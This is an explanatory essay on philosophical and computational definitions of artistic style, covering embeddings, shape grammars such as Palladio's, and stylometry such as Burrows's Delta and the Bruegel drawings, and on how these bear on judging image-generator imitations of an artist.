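# Mathematical definitions of artistic style and how they bear on judging AI imitations

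## What "style" means and what a definition would have to do

Artistic style is the manner in which a person or group makes art. People usually distinguish it from content, which is what a work depicts. They use the word both for the manner that a period, school or movement shares (general style, such as Impressionism) and for the manner that marks one artist's works (individual style, such as El Greco's). German art historians made style a central tool of their discipline in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, using it to date works and trace them to their makers. Computer scientists have since looked for a formal definition of style, meaning a rule or computation that determines, without further human judgement, whether or how far works share a style.

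Image generators, trained models that produce pictures from a text prompt or an example image, have given the search for a definition of style a practical purpose. Suppose a publisher asks a generator for a book cover "in the style of" a living painter. The result copies no single canvas, but it uses the painter's palette, draws hands the way the painter does, and shows an empty room at dusk, as the painter's pictures often do. If the painter objects, an editor, a moderator at the company that runs the generator, or perhaps a judge has to decide whether the cover is too close to the painter's work (though copyright law generally protects particular works and not styles). That person needs to know which of the shared features belong to the painter's style, how much sharing is too much, and whether other painters have the same features. Philosophers and art historians disagree about which features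 belong to a style, and their disagreement affects every attempt to compute an answer.

### General style and individual style

The American art historian Meyer Schapiro, in an essay of 1953, defined style as the "constant form", or the shared qualities, in the art of an individual or a group. Palmer and Sluis (2024), in *The Automation of Style*, call this the classic definition. It suits computation, because a program can compare works and treat whatever recurs as the style. But a fuller formula from the same essay, quoted in a review in caa.reviews, describes style as a system of forms "with a quality and a meaningful expression" that makes an artist's personality or a group's outlook visible. By that definition, a feature that recurs but expresses nothing has a weak claim to be part of the style.

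Schapiro's definition covers both individual artists and whole movements. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim argued in 1979 that individual style and general style are different kinds of thing. Davies's encyclopedia entry *Art, Style and Genre* (2005) reports that Wollheim divided general style into universal, period and school styles, and held that all of them are taxonomic, meaning that they are ways of classifying works. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy more bluntly describes general styles, on Wollheim's view, as inventions of historians who organise their knowledge to suit their own interests. On this view, historians with other interests could draw the lines elsewhere without making a mistake.

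Wollheim treated individual style as generative. A description of a painter's style picks out the elements of the pictures that depend on "processes or operations characteristic of his acting as a painter", which Wollheim called style processes. In each, the painter takes some of the available resources (a kind of line, say, or a way of setting a figure against its ground) and is disposed to act on them in a rule-like way. The style therefore has "psychological reality", because it exists in the painter's dispositions and causes the pictures to look as they do. Wollheim's main argument was that people use style to explain things. If a critic says that a hand looks odd because that is how this painter handles hands, the remark explains the hand only if the painter really has such a habit, and not if the style is just a label for a group of similar pictures.

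If Wollheim is right, a list of visible traits is only evidence of an individual style. Two painters could arrive at the same traits by different processes and so have different styles.

### Subject matter as part of style

Most attempts to compute style begin by separating it from content. In *The Status of Style* (1975), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that this separation is a mistake. He gave the example of two historians, one who writes about a period through its battles and another who writes about it through its social changes. Even if their sentences are equally plain, they differ in literary style, and the difference lies entirely in what they choose to say. Likewise, Goya and El Greco characteristically differ in subject matter as well as in drawing and feeling.

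Not every difference of subject is a difference of style. A historian who focuses on battles can move on to another century and say entirely different things in the same style. Goodman therefore needed a test that could apply to both form and content, and he settled on two conditions. First, the feature must be part of how the work functions as a symbol. The work must depict it, express it, or serve as a sample of it, as a tailor's swatch is a sample of its colour and weave but not of its size or shape. Second, the feature must be characteristic of some author, period, place or school. A trait that appears only occasionally in an artist's work can meet this condition if it almost never appears in other people's.

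Goodman's first condition excludes some statistics that can identify an author reliably. A novelist might, for example, begin the second word of a sentence with a consonant more often than other writers do. Goodman denied that this is a feature of style, even if it identifies the author, because the novels do not display it in the way they display their rhythm or gloom. The chemistry of a painter's pigments and the signature in the corner are excluded for the same reason. This condition is probably the hardest part of the theory to turn into a procedure. A computer can find thousands of regularities that identify an artist, but it has no obvious way to tell which of them the works display. Goodman conceded that human critics often find this difficult too, and he held that nobody can compile a fixed catalogue of the elementary properties of style.

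Palmer and Sluis asked the image generator Midjourney (version 5.2) for a Paris street in the style of the photographer Henri Cartier-Bresson. The result had the silhouetted figures and damp streets familiar from his photographs, but it looked staged and lacked the split-second timing he is famous for. When they asked for a New York park in the style of Diane Arbus, the image had the portrait format and blurred trees of her pictures, but it showed attractive young women who could have been fashion models, whereas Arbus preferred to photograph outsiders. The test used only a few prompts on a generator that newer ones have surpassed, and the judgments are those of two critics. Still, we would expect these failures if a photographer's style includes choosing whom to photograph and when.

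### How a work seems to have been made

The American philosopher Kendall Walton tied style to how a work appears to have been made. As Currie (2021) explains in *The agency in art*, his argument starts from the observation that many style words, such as flamboyant, timid, deliberate and witty, describe a way of acting. Walton proposed that a painting in a flamboyant style is one that appears to have been made flamboyantly, even if the real process was quite different. A painter can labour for weeks over a canvas that looks as if it took one joyful afternoon, and its style is still joyful.

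This separates Walton from Wollheim, who thinks the real process determines style. It also addresses a problem with tying style to the artist's actual character. The philosopher Jenefer Robinson pointed out that Tolstoy was by some accounts querulous and intolerant, while the personality expressed in *Anna Karenina* is compassionate. Walton could attribute the compassion to an "apparent artist", the maker whom the work suggests.

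Appearances vary from one viewer to another, however, and Currie worries that style would then vary with them. Natural objects are also a problem, because Half Dome in Yosemite looks as though a giant had sliced it with a bread knife, but Currie, like Walton, does not want to give it a style. (Goodman, by contrast, allowed that there could be a sunrise in Mandalay style.) Currie therefore proposes that whether a thing has a style depends on whether someone made it, while which style it has depends partly on how it seems to have been made, provided that impression is not an accidental result of the making. Even so, many descriptions of style do not fit Walton's pattern. A critic who finds decorative splendour in the work of Gentile da Fabriano, an Italian painter of the early fifteenth century, means only that his workshop reliably produced splendid things, not that he painted splendidly.

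A generated picture can look as though someone painted it in a fury when nobody painted it. If prompting and running a generator counts as making, that look may well satisfy Currie's condition, since a generator trained on paintings with that look produces it reliably rather than by luck. Hopkins and Riggle (2021), in *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals*, leave open whether a computer's output can have a style of its own. They suggest that people who see style in it may be extending a habit they learned from human work.

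### El Greco's clouds

A case from Hopkins and Riggle shows how these theories differ, even though they can look like different wordings of one idea. El Greco's clouds share the peculiar palette and stretched forms of his figures. They imagine a student who learned to paint clouds from El Greco and does it by rote, so that his clouds look exactly like his teacher's. Otherwise he likes quiet, ordinary countryside of the kind Corot painted two centuries later. Does the sky in one of this student's landscapes have El Greco's style?

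| Account | What decides | The student's clouds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schapiro | Recurring form | In El Greco's style, since the forms are the same |
| Goodman | Characteristic features of what the work depicts, expresses or displays | In El Greco's style, though the placid subject is not |
| Wollheim, as general style | A historian's classification | School of El Greco, if that grouping is useful |
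| Wollheim, as individual style | The painter's own processes | Not El Greco's, since his dispositions did not produce them |
| Walton | How the work seems to have been made | The same restless manner as El Greco's, unless the calm fields cancel it |
| Hopkins and Riggle | The ideals the artist has for the work | Not part of the student's style, since they express no ideal of his |

The table applies each theory to a case that most of the theorists never discussed, and defenders might dispute a row. The last row draws on Hopkins and Riggle, who hold that an artist's style expresses what the artist is trying to achieve. El Greco sought feverish exaggeration, so the way he painted clouds is part of his style, but the fact that he painted them is not. Hopkins and Riggle suggest that the reverse may be true of Corot. He wanted the beauty of an ordinary day, so having clouds in the picture matters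 to his style, but the exact way he painted them may not. A program that always counts subject matter as content, not style, would get Corot's style wrong.

They also split the question "is this in A's style?" into whether the work belongs to a certain style, who owns that style, and who is able to work in it. Ownership is a matter of history and usually goes to whoever developed the style. Forgers and workshop assistants show that people can work in styles they do not own. The dispute over the book cover is about whether it belongs to the painter's style, and nobody thinks the generator owns that style. The theories in the table differ most about what makes a work belong to a style.

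### Why art historians backed away, and why the word came back

Art historians began to distrust the concept of style well before computer scientists took it up, partly because they were suspicious of grand schemes. The Swiss historian Heinrich Wölfflin had explained the change from the High Renaissance to the Baroque through paired opposites, most famously linear and painterly, and believed that styles develop by an internal logic. Davies reports that in 1962 the art historian James Ackerman objected to the determinism in such accounts and explained change through individual artists trying to solve problems in their work. According to Palmer and Sluis, after postmodernism arrived in the late twentieth century, critics came to see style as a conservative and superficial way to understand art, one that focused too much on individuals and made influence look too tidy. Attention to an artist's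 style survived mainly among dealers and connoisseurs, who needed it to authenticate works.

Scholars have also criticized the concept itself. The University of Geneva's *Styles Revisited* quotes the art historian James Elkins, who called style "an inherently partly incoherent concept, opaque to analysis". The philosopher Berel Lang, whom Munsterberg quotes, went further and called it a version of fiction.

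Palmer and Sluis trace the revival of the word "style" in image processing to work such as a 2014 study by Karayev and colleagues, who wanted programs to recognise visual style and drew their categories from groups that amateur photographers had set up on Flickr. The styles included camera modes (macro), moods and genres (horror, vintage), kinds of composition (minimal) and weather (hazy, sunny). Later programs repainted a photograph in the manner of a chosen painting, and text-to-image generators let users type an artist's name into a prompt. One online guide to Midjourney listed 660 photographers as styles. By this stage the word meant little more than how something looked, and most of the arguments about personality, making and subject had dropped out of the discussion.

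In a seminar announcement, *The question of Style*, Joyeux-Prunel (2022) asked why her fellow art historians distrusted a notion that seems to be common sense, and said that the vogue for computational methods obliged them to return to it. The journal *Artl@s Bulletin* then devoted an issue to style, *Style Revisited* (2024). Her article in that issue gives, according to its title, eight good reasons to reject the notion of style and three to use it nonetheless.

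In *Unlimited Editions*, Leitch and Chen (2025) make a sharper protest from within computing. They argue that style is more than visual appearance. It is a way of seeing that an artist reaches by struggling with the influence of predecessors and the limits of the available tools. They take their idea of influence from the critic Harold Bloom, who held that poets make something new by creatively misreading earlier poets. Their historical case is Impressionism. The collapsible paint tube of 1841 let painters carry bright colours outdoors, photography had begun to take over exact depiction, and the Impressionists developed loose brushwork and unmixed colour in response. Thomas Kinkade, an American painter who sold glowing cottage scenes in enormous numbers, made pictures that look impressionistic, but Leitch and Chen deny that they are Impressionist. They regard his work as a form of style transfer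 done by hand, because he applied a solution that others had already found.

This argument explains well why people value a style and why an artist might resent its automation, but it is much less useful for judging whether a picture is too close to a style. It would exclude Kinkade's paintings even if they had matched Renoir's stroke for stroke, because it concerns who earned the style rather than how closely a picture resembles it. Leitch and Chen also make the practical proposal that a generated picture should carry a record of the works that shaped it and how strongly each one did. That would need a reliable way to trace an output back to particular training images, which they sketch but do not build.

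### Three jobs for a formal definition

A formal definition can be useful without settling any of this, as long as its purpose is clear. It might serve three purposes.

One task for a definition is to group pictures that share a manner. There is no final authority to check the grouping against. If Wollheim is right about general style, the boundaries are partly a matter of convenience, and experts do not always sort the same pictures the same way.

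Another job of a definition is to tell artists apart. Given a painting and a list of candidates, it has to pick the right one, and here there is usually a correct answer. But a program can be right for reasons unrelated to style. A network trained to name painters from photographs of their canvases might be relying on signatures or on how a particular museum lights its rooms. Goodman's example of the novelist and the consonants raises the same problem in literature.

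Finally, a definition has to make it possible to produce new works in the style. Willats and Durand come close in *Defining Pictorial Style*. They define a style as a distinctive combination of pictorial devices, which they sort into four systems. Roughly, these cover how the picture lays out space, what its lines or patches of colour stand for, what physical marks the artist made, and attributes such as colour. They analyse pictures by Poussin, Rembrandt and an ancient Greek vase painter in these terms, and suggest treating each description as a hypothesis about the implicit rules that generated the picture. Such a hypothesis can fail, because rules inferred from a Poussin and applied to a new subject may produce a picture that looks nothing like his work.

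A definition that does one of these jobs well may fail at the others. Counting consonants might identify an author every time, but it would be useless as a guide to writing a novel. A generator may produce convincing pictures without giving anyone a way to measure how close they are to the style they imitate. The editor with the disputed book cover mostly needs a definition that tells artists apart, because no single painter has a grievance against a cover that merely looks Impressionist.

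### How a computer compares two pictures

Many current measures of style use a trained network to turn each picture's pixels into a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, called an embedding. The network learns to give similar embeddings to pictures that count as alike, and what counts as alike depends on the training. The measures then compare two pictures by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, a score from -1 to 1 for how closely the two lists, as vectors, point in the same direction.

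Suppose each picture's embedding has only two numbers, the first rising with loose brushwork and the second with warm colour (in real embeddings the individual numbers seldom have such neat meanings). The new picture has the embedding (3, 4), and a painting by artist A, the artist named in the prompt, has (4, 3). To find their similarity, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, then divide by the product of the embeddings' lengths. The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, here √(9 + 16) = 5 for both, so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

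| Picture | Embedding | Length | Cosine similarity to the new picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New picture | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 |
| Painting by artist A | (4, 3) | 5 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Painting by artist B | (5, 12) | 13 | 63/65 ≈ 0.97 |
| Painting by artist C | (4, -3) | 5 | 0/25 = 0 |

Only direction matters. If the new picture had the embedding (6, 8), every score in the last column would stay the same.

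A score of 0.96 may look like strong evidence of imitation if artist A is the only point of comparison. But if artist B is added, the new picture may turn out to be slightly closer to B, whom the prompt never mentioned. Perhaps A and B belong to the same movement and the generator has reproduced only what they share. The works and artists against which a new work is compared make up the reference set, and changing that set can reverse the verdict on the same picture. Goodman's requirement that a stylistic feature be characteristic of someone also implies a reference set, since a feature is characteristic of a painter only by contrast with other painters.

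The student's clouds are harder for this method because it uses only the finished surface. If a patch of his sky is identical to a patch of El Greco's, the network returns the same list for photographs of both, so their similarity is exactly 1. The surface is enough for Schapiro's recurring forms, and it might be enough for Walton's appearances if the network responds to what viewers notice. The processes Wollheim cared about and the ideals in Hopkins and Riggle's theory are not in the pixels. A program could take account of them only if someone also supplied a record of how the picture came to be made.

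## Style as a set of rules for making works

A definition of style can include how works are made by describing a procedure that would produce them. In 1972 George Stiny and James Gips proposed shape grammars, a way of writing such procedures for painting and sculpture. The idea comes from linguistics, where a grammar is a finite set of rules that generates the sentences of a language. A shape grammar generates designs instead, so in *Digital Temples* Figueiredo, Castro e Costa and colleagues use "language" for the set of designs a grammar can produce.

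A shape grammar has a vocabulary of shapes, a starting shape and replacement rules, each of which allows one shape to be replaced by another wherever it appears. Most grammars also use labels, which are marks that guide the process and are removed before the design is finished. If a grammar defines a style, the style is the set of all finished designs that the rules can produce from the starting shape.

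### A small example

Imagine a painter who divides square canvases with straight lines. The vocabulary consists of rectangles, plus a dot that marks the rectangle to work on next. The starting shape is a square, 8 units on each side, with the dot inside it. There are three rules:

- Vertical cut: divide the dotted rectangle into equal left and right halves, and move the dot to the right half.
- Horizontal cut: divide the dotted rectangle into equal upper and lower halves, and move the dot to the upper half.
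- Stop: erase the dot.

Here is one way to apply them.

| Step | Rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Starting shape | One 8 × 8 square, dotted |
| 1 | Vertical cut | Two rectangles 4 wide and 8 high, with the dot in the right one |
| 2 | Horizontal cut | The right rectangle becomes two 4 × 4 squares, with the dot in the upper one |
| 3 | Vertical cut | The upper square becomes two strips 2 wide and 4 high, with the dot in the right one |
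| 4 | Stop | The dot disappears and the picture is finished |

Two cuts are available at each step, so there are two pictures with one cut, four with two and eight with three, and the painter can go on cutting forever. A picture whose only line is a third of the way across the canvas is outside the style, because no sequence of rules draws it. Nobody has to judge this by eye, so the grammar is a formal definition of the style.

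### Palladio's villas

The best-known grammar of a real style describes the villas of Andrea Palladio, a sixteenth-century Italian architect who published their plans in a treatise along with advice on designing them. *The Palladian grammar* (Stiny and Mitchell, 1978) gives 72 rules that generate villa ground plans in eight stages.

The first rules draw a grid of rectangles that is symmetrical about a central line (for most of the villas it has five columns and three rows). A rule then puts an exterior wall around the grid. Neighbouring cells merge into rooms, which may be rectangular or shaped like an I, a T or a cross. A plan can have only one room that is not a rectangle, and it must lie across the central line. Later rules shift interior walls slightly, add porticos and columns, and insert windows. Away from the central line, an interior door can go only where a line joining two opposite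 windows crosses a wall, which produces the rows of aligned doorways typical of Palladio's houses. The last stage erases the labels, which works only if the earlier stages were carried out correctly. Stiny and Mitchell followed the whole process for the Villa Malcontenta.

They set three tests for a definition of a style. It should explain what the known buildings have in common, let readers decide whether another building belongs, and provide a way to design new ones. They thought their grammar clearly passed, but called it a partial definition because it didn't cover facades or the details of proportion.

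The second test is easier to pass than it sounds, because any set of rules divides plans into those it can produce and those it cannot. The question is whether it divides them correctly. Stiny and Mitchell's evidence is that their grammar generates the main features of most of the villa plans in the treatise, but they wrote the grammar from those same plans. They admitted that it was "arbitrary in certain respects". They could have used only the villas that were built, for example, and they had to decide which irregularities in the drawings were accidents.

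### Wright's houses and Diebenkorn's lines

Koning and Eizenberg (1981), in *The Language of the Prairie*, wrote a three-dimensional grammar for the prairie houses of the American architect Frank Lloyd Wright, based on eleven of them. The rules start with a fireplace, add blocks around it, some overlapping others, and assign the blocks to different functions in the house. The blocks resemble the wooden ones that the educator Friedrich Froebel designed for children, and *The Language of Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie Houses* notes that Wright acknowledged their influence on him. This gives the rules some support beyond the houses themselves. Koning and Eizenberg used the grammar to design three new houses. Other scholars have since objected that the way rooms connect and the way people used them matter more to Wright's style than the massing of the blocks.

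Russell Kirsch, a computer scientist, and Joan Kirsch, an art historian, applied the method to the *Ocean Park* paintings of the American artist Richard Diebenkorn, large abstract canvases with thin washes of colour over a framework of horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines. Peterson (2012), in *Ocean Park*, explains that the washes are translucent enough to show the order in which Diebenkorn put down the elements. The Kirsches found that every line depended on the others, and they wrote roughly 42 rules covering the sequence of lines and Diebenkorn's habit of nesting forms inside forms. *The Anatomy of Painting Style* (Kirsch and Kirsch, 1988) also reports progress on the *Constellation* series by the Spanish painter Joan Miró, where the problem was the shapes themselves.

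The Kirsches argued that a computer description of a style has an advantage over a verbal one because people can test it by having it generate new compositions. If a critic calls Diebenkorn's lines "taut", it is hard to say what would prove the critic wrong, whereas a bad rule will eventually produce a bad picture. But someone still has to judge the picture, and a scholar who has spent months on the rules may not be the best person to do it.

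### Noll's experiment with a Mondrian

A. Michael Noll, a researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had already put a similar question to outsiders. Noll (1966), *Human or Machine*, compares Piet Mondrian's *Composition with Lines* (1917), an abstract painting of short black horizontal and vertical bars, with a picture Noll programmed a computer to draw. His program was a set of rules for making pictures of a certain kind, though not a shape grammar.

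Noll noticed that the outline of the Mondrian is a circle cropped at the edges, and that the bars near the top are shorter. His program scattered bars at random inside a circle, each equally likely to be horizontal or vertical. It chose their lengths and widths at random within fixed limits and shortened any bar in a curved region at the top. Noll adjusted the program by trial and error until the result looked reasonably similar to the painting. He then photocopied both pictures so that differences in photographic quality would not reveal which was which.

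He showed the copies to 100 people, 98 of them employees of the laboratories, and asked which picture they preferred and which one the computer had made. Only 28 per cent correctly identified the computer picture, and 59 per cent preferred it. The order of the questions made no significant difference.

The identification result suggests that the program had not captured Mondrian's style. If the pictures had been indistinguishable, about half the subjects would have guessed correctly. Instead, 72 per cent chose the Mondrian as the computer's work, which means that most of them saw a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Noll's explanation was that many people expected a machine to be orderly and thought of randomness as human. Mondrian had placed the bars with care, and the resulting order, which the program's rules missed, led people to attribute his picture to the computer.

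The preference result is weaker. If 100 people chose between the two pictures at random, 59 or more would pick the computer picture about 4 per cent of the time, and a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 9 per cent of the time. Noll also reported that technical staff identified the computer picture more often than other staff (35 against 13 per cent) and called the difference highly significant, but his test statistic, 149.8, is impossible for a table of this kind with 100 people. Recalculating it from his percentages gives about 4, which is only just significant.

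Noll pointed out that he had used one painting and one computer picture, and that photocopies remove any effect of size or painting technique. He did not ask the separate question of whether the computer picture was in Mondrian's style. Schubbach, in *AI and Art*, adds that the choice between "human" and "machine" hides how much human work went into the computer picture. Noll noticed the circle, wrote the rule for the top of the picture and decided when the result looked right.

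### Whose rules are they?

Most shape grammars of existing styles share a weakness in that an analyst infers the rules from finished works. Kirsch, Ressler and Kirsch (1988) acknowledge this in *Computers Viewing Artists at Work*, describing a scholar with deep knowledge of the paintings who teaches their structure to the computer. For Wollheim, who located individual style in the painter's own processes, it would matter whether Diebenkorn actually worked by such rules. Peterson interviewed Diebenkorn about the project in the 1980s and found him "gently skeptical". Diebenkorn said that he was always trying to do things differently and that a picture came alive for him through surprise, adding, "I'm not sure that the computer allows for that."

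This is not decisive, since people can follow rules without knowing it. Native speakers obey grammatical rules they could not state, and a painter may be surprised by every canvas and still nest forms the same way each time. But it does mean that a grammar that reproduces the pictures is not, by itself, evidence about how the painter made them.

Palladio is an unusually favourable case because he wrote down many of his own rules, and Stiny and Mitchell translated some of them directly. Even when the rules are written down, the analyst has to make choices. Figueiredo and colleagues based a grammar for churches entirely on an unillustrated fifteenth-century treatise by the architect Leon Battista Alberti. Alberti says he would prefer the main chapel to be one twelfth larger than the others. They took this to mean a ratio of 12 to 11, and also allowed equal sizes because Alberti states only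 a preference. They planned to revise the grammar later, because some of Alberti's own buildings contradict his book.

### Many grammars for the same works

A different procedure also works for the small example. The painter starts with a small rectangle in the top right corner of the canvas, adds an equal rectangle to its left or beneath it, treats the pair as one rectangle, and repeats until the canvas is full. Starting with a strip 2 wide and 4 high, the painter adds an equal strip to the left, then a 4 × 4 square beneath, then a rectangle 4 wide and 8 high to the left. This gives exactly the picture in the table. With suitable starting rectangles, this building-up grammar produces all the same pictures as the cutting grammar, so nobody could tell which one the painter had used from the layouts alone, even with every canvas the painter ever made.

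Palladio's designs also have more than one grammar. *A new palladian shape grammar* (2012) presents a second grammar for the villas, based on subdividing a plan, to test whether different grammars can generate the same designs. Its rules are more economical than the original grammar's. *Mathematical Analysis and Generation of Palladian Designs* offers another, with four stages and eleven sets of rules. Economy of rules is a sensible reason to prefer one grammar over another, though Palladio had no reason to care about it.

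If two grammars produce exactly the same designs, it doesn't matter which one is used to decide whether a new work belongs to the style. A more serious problem arises when they agree only on the known works. Suppose our painter left five pictures, all of which the cutting grammar can produce. A looser grammar, in which the dot may move to either half after a cut, can produce them too. With three cuts, the strict grammar allows 8 pictures and the loose one allows 32, so 24 possible pictures belong to the style under the loose grammar but not under the strict one. The five surviving works fit both grammars and can't settle which is right. If the alleged imitation is one of those 24, whether it counts as in the style depends on which grammar the analyst wrote.

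### Designs that the artist did not make

Grammars are meant to produce works that the artist never made, but some of those works may look wrong. Stiny and Mitchell (1978), in *Counting Palladian Plans*, listed every room layout their grammar allows on grids of 3 × 3 and 5 × 3 cells and identified the ones Palladio had published. In a companion article, *An Evaluation of Palladian Plans*, Stiny and Gips (1978) set out to judge the aesthetic merit of every plan in the catalogue. They needed separate criteria to do this, because under the grammar all the plans are equally Palladian.

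Some of the trouble came from proportion, because Stiny and Mitchell had left its rules as an exercise for the reader. Seebohm (1991), in *A Possible Palladian Villa*, recalls that their work seemed to have settled the question until George Hersey and Richard Freedman showed that actual dimensions required further rules. In *Possible Palladian villas*, Hersey and Freedman used a computer to try each rule in every possible application, and they included some villas that their subtitle calls "instructively impossible". Seebohm's own program compared generated villas with Palladio's and used the disagreements to formulate new rules. *The Design Space of Schematic Palladian Plans for Two Villa Topologies* (2001) describes programs that discard plans that break known constraints, such as a limit on how long and narrow a room may be.

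This is a reasonable way to improve a grammar, but an analyst can keep adding rules until the grammar produces only the known works and rejects every new one, including any that Palladio might have designed the following year. An artist's disapproval also may not show that a work is outside the style. Painters throw away canvases in their own style because they are dull or clumsy, so a plan that Palladio would have refused to build might still be Palladian.

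### What a grammar could say about an imitation

Stiny and Mitchell suggested using their grammar to study imitation. Later architects, among them Lord Burlington in eighteenth-century England, revived Palladio's manner, and the grammar could separate the features of their buildings that follow his practice from those that depart from it. This seems to be the most useful thing a grammar offers a judge of imitations, because an analyst can point to the rule that a plan breaks, and a critic can dispute that rule. *Mathematical Analysis and Generation of Palladian Designs* also measures how far each villa departs from the rules.

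A grammar needs a reference set too, though, since our small one would accept any suitably divided canvas, whoever painted it.

The bigger limitation for painting is that existing grammars mostly describe layout. The Kirsches could not capture Diebenkorn's colours, texture or brushwork, and Peterson says they concentrated on the geometry underneath. They also justified this focus on principle, arguing in *Computer Grammars for the Syntactical Analysis of Paintings* (1989) that an artist's most lasting personal stamp is how they handle formal possibilities, and that a grammar can express this. But brushwork is one of those possibilities too, and Martino complained in *The Immediacy of the Artist's Mark In Shape Computation* (2006) that work on shape grammars still did not consider the mark of the artist's hand.

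Architects may mind this less, since other people build from their plans, and Sass (2025) is still developing grammars for producing wooden houses by machine. But a grammar leaves out much of what the painter objects to in the book cover. It might describe how the painter arranges an empty room. The palette and the way the painter draws hands would need a different kind of rule, and nobody is likely to write such rules by inspection for thousands of living artists.

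## Style as measurable traits of a body of work

Writing a shape grammar requires an analyst who already understands the works. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, requires less understanding but more data. The analyst measures some small traits in many works by known makers, then checks which maker's measurements are closest to those of a disputed work. The best traits are usually ones the maker hardly controls. A forger will copy a painter's favourite subjects and colours because everyone notices them, but probably won't match a habit that even the painter was unaware of.

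*Statistics, vision, and the analysis of artistic style* (Graham, Hughes and colleagues, 2011) points out that literary scholars already have established techniques for settling questions of authorship, and suggests building similar ones for pictures.

### Counting common words

In 2002 John Burrows proposed a measure now called Burrows's Delta. It uses the most common words in a collection of texts, typically 50 to 500 of them, and most are words like "the" and "of". *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) explains that these words are chosen because they carry little or no meaning and authors use them unconsciously.

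The analyst starts with how often each word occurs in each text, say per 1,000 words. A difference of three occurrences means little for "the" and a lot for a scarcer word, so the analyst converts each frequency into a z-score. This is the number of standard deviations (a measure of how much the texts typically vary) by which the frequency lies above or below the average for the collection. For word i in text T,

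zᵢ(T) = (fᵢ(T) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where fᵢ(T) is the word's frequency in the text, μᵢ is its average frequency and σᵢ is its standard deviation. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the disputed text Q and those of author A, ignoring plus and minus signs:

Δ(Q, A) = (1/m) × Σ |zᵢ(Q) − zᵢ(A)|

Here m is the number of words. The candidate with the lowest Delta is the likeliest author.

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and we count only three words.

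| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| and | 30 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| upon | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Converting these frequencies to z-scores gives the following.

| Word | Disputed text | Author A | Author B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
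| and | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| upon | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Delta | | | | 1.5/3 = 0.5 | 3/3 = 1 |

Author A is more likely to have written the disputed text. The texts in the collection hardly vary in their use of "upon", so an author who never uses it stands out. Without scaling, B would have seemed more likely, because B's raw frequencies differ from those of the disputed text by only 3 in total, against 10 for A. In the 2022 paper *Boosting word frequencies in authorship attribution*, scaling raises the score of the same kind of distance from 0.679 to 0.823, where 1 is perfect.

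The result also depends on the reference set, here the collection used to calculate the standard deviations. The collection's averages don't matter because, as *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) notes, they cancel when we subtract one z-score from another. If the collection included older books that vary more in their use of "upon", the standard deviation for that word might be 4 instead of 1. Author B's Delta would then fall to 0.25 while A's stayed at 0.5, making B the more likely author even though the three texts had not changed.

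Delta works well on real texts. *Stylometric Analysis of Early Modern Period English Plays* (2016) reports 91.3 per cent accuracy when using it to attribute plays among six authors. This figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers used the number of words that gave the highest accuracy.

The frequency of some common words still depends on the subject of the text. A story about two sisters will contain "she" more often than a story about a ship's crew, whoever wrote them. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) therefore removes pronouns from the list, along with any word that appears in too few of the texts.

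Delta also always gives some candidate the lowest score, even if the real author isn't among the candidates. The study of Luke proposes estimating the probability that this candidate is the real author.

### Bruegel's drawings

A drawing has no words to count, so the analyst first has to decide what to measure. The Dutch connoisseur Maurits van Dantzig (1903–1960) divided each stroke into a beginning, a middle and an end, and compared how long, how dark and what shape each part was. He looked at other traits too, and his list could run to more than a hundred items. He theorized that an artist's own strokes are spontaneous while an imitator's are inhibited. Van Dantzig meant people to compare strokes by eye, and *Picasso, Matisse, or a Fake?* (2017) adapts his approach so that a computer can measure large numbers of them.

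Lyu, Rockmore and Farid (2004), in *A digital technique for art authentication*, studied 13 landscape drawings without separating out the strokes. Scholars had at some time attributed all 13 to Pieter Bruegel the Elder, the sixteenth-century Flemish artist. Experts now accept eight as his and regard the other five as imitations. This verdict doesn't rest on style alone. According to Smithsonian Magazine, scholars exposed several supposed Bruegels in the early 1990s by discovering that the paper was made after 1569, the year he died.

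The procedure had five steps:

1. They scanned slides of the drawings, cropped each scan to a central square of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, and converted it to grey so that the result would depend on the strokes and not on colour.
2. They cut each square into 64 patches of 256 × 256 pixels.
3. They applied wavelet filters to each patch. A wavelet filter responds to changes in brightness at one scale and in one direction, so a set of them records how much fine and coarse detail the patch contains and which way it runs.
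4. For three scales and three directions, they calculated the mean and variance of the filter responses, their skewness (how lopsided they are) and their kurtosis (roughly, how often extreme values occur). This gave 36 numbers. They then predicted the size of each response from seven of its neighbours and calculated the same four statistics for the errors, which gave another 36.
5. Each drawing was now a cloud of 64 points with 72 coordinates each. To compare two drawings, they took every point in either cloud, found the nearest point in the other cloud, and kept the largest of these distances.

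Finally, they placed the 13 drawings in a three-dimensional space that preserved the distances between them as closely as possible. The eight Bruegels lay 0.17 to 0.90 from their common centre, and the imitations 1.33 to 2.20 from it. One of the imitations shows the same subject as a real Bruegel, a mule caravan on a hillside, so subject matter alone can't explain the difference.

Measuring from the centre of the Bruegels slightly exaggerates how far away the imitations are. Even if a single artist had made all 13 drawings, the five outside the group would typically lie about 13 per cent farther from its centre than the eight inside it. But the imitations were more than three times as far away as the Bruegels on average, so this bias can't account for the result. A bigger worry is that there were only 13 drawings, and the researchers knew the status of all of them while developing the method.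 They had also tried a version without directional filters, which generally did poorly. The filters may also have responded to something besides Bruegel's hand, since paper from a different period might have a different grain.

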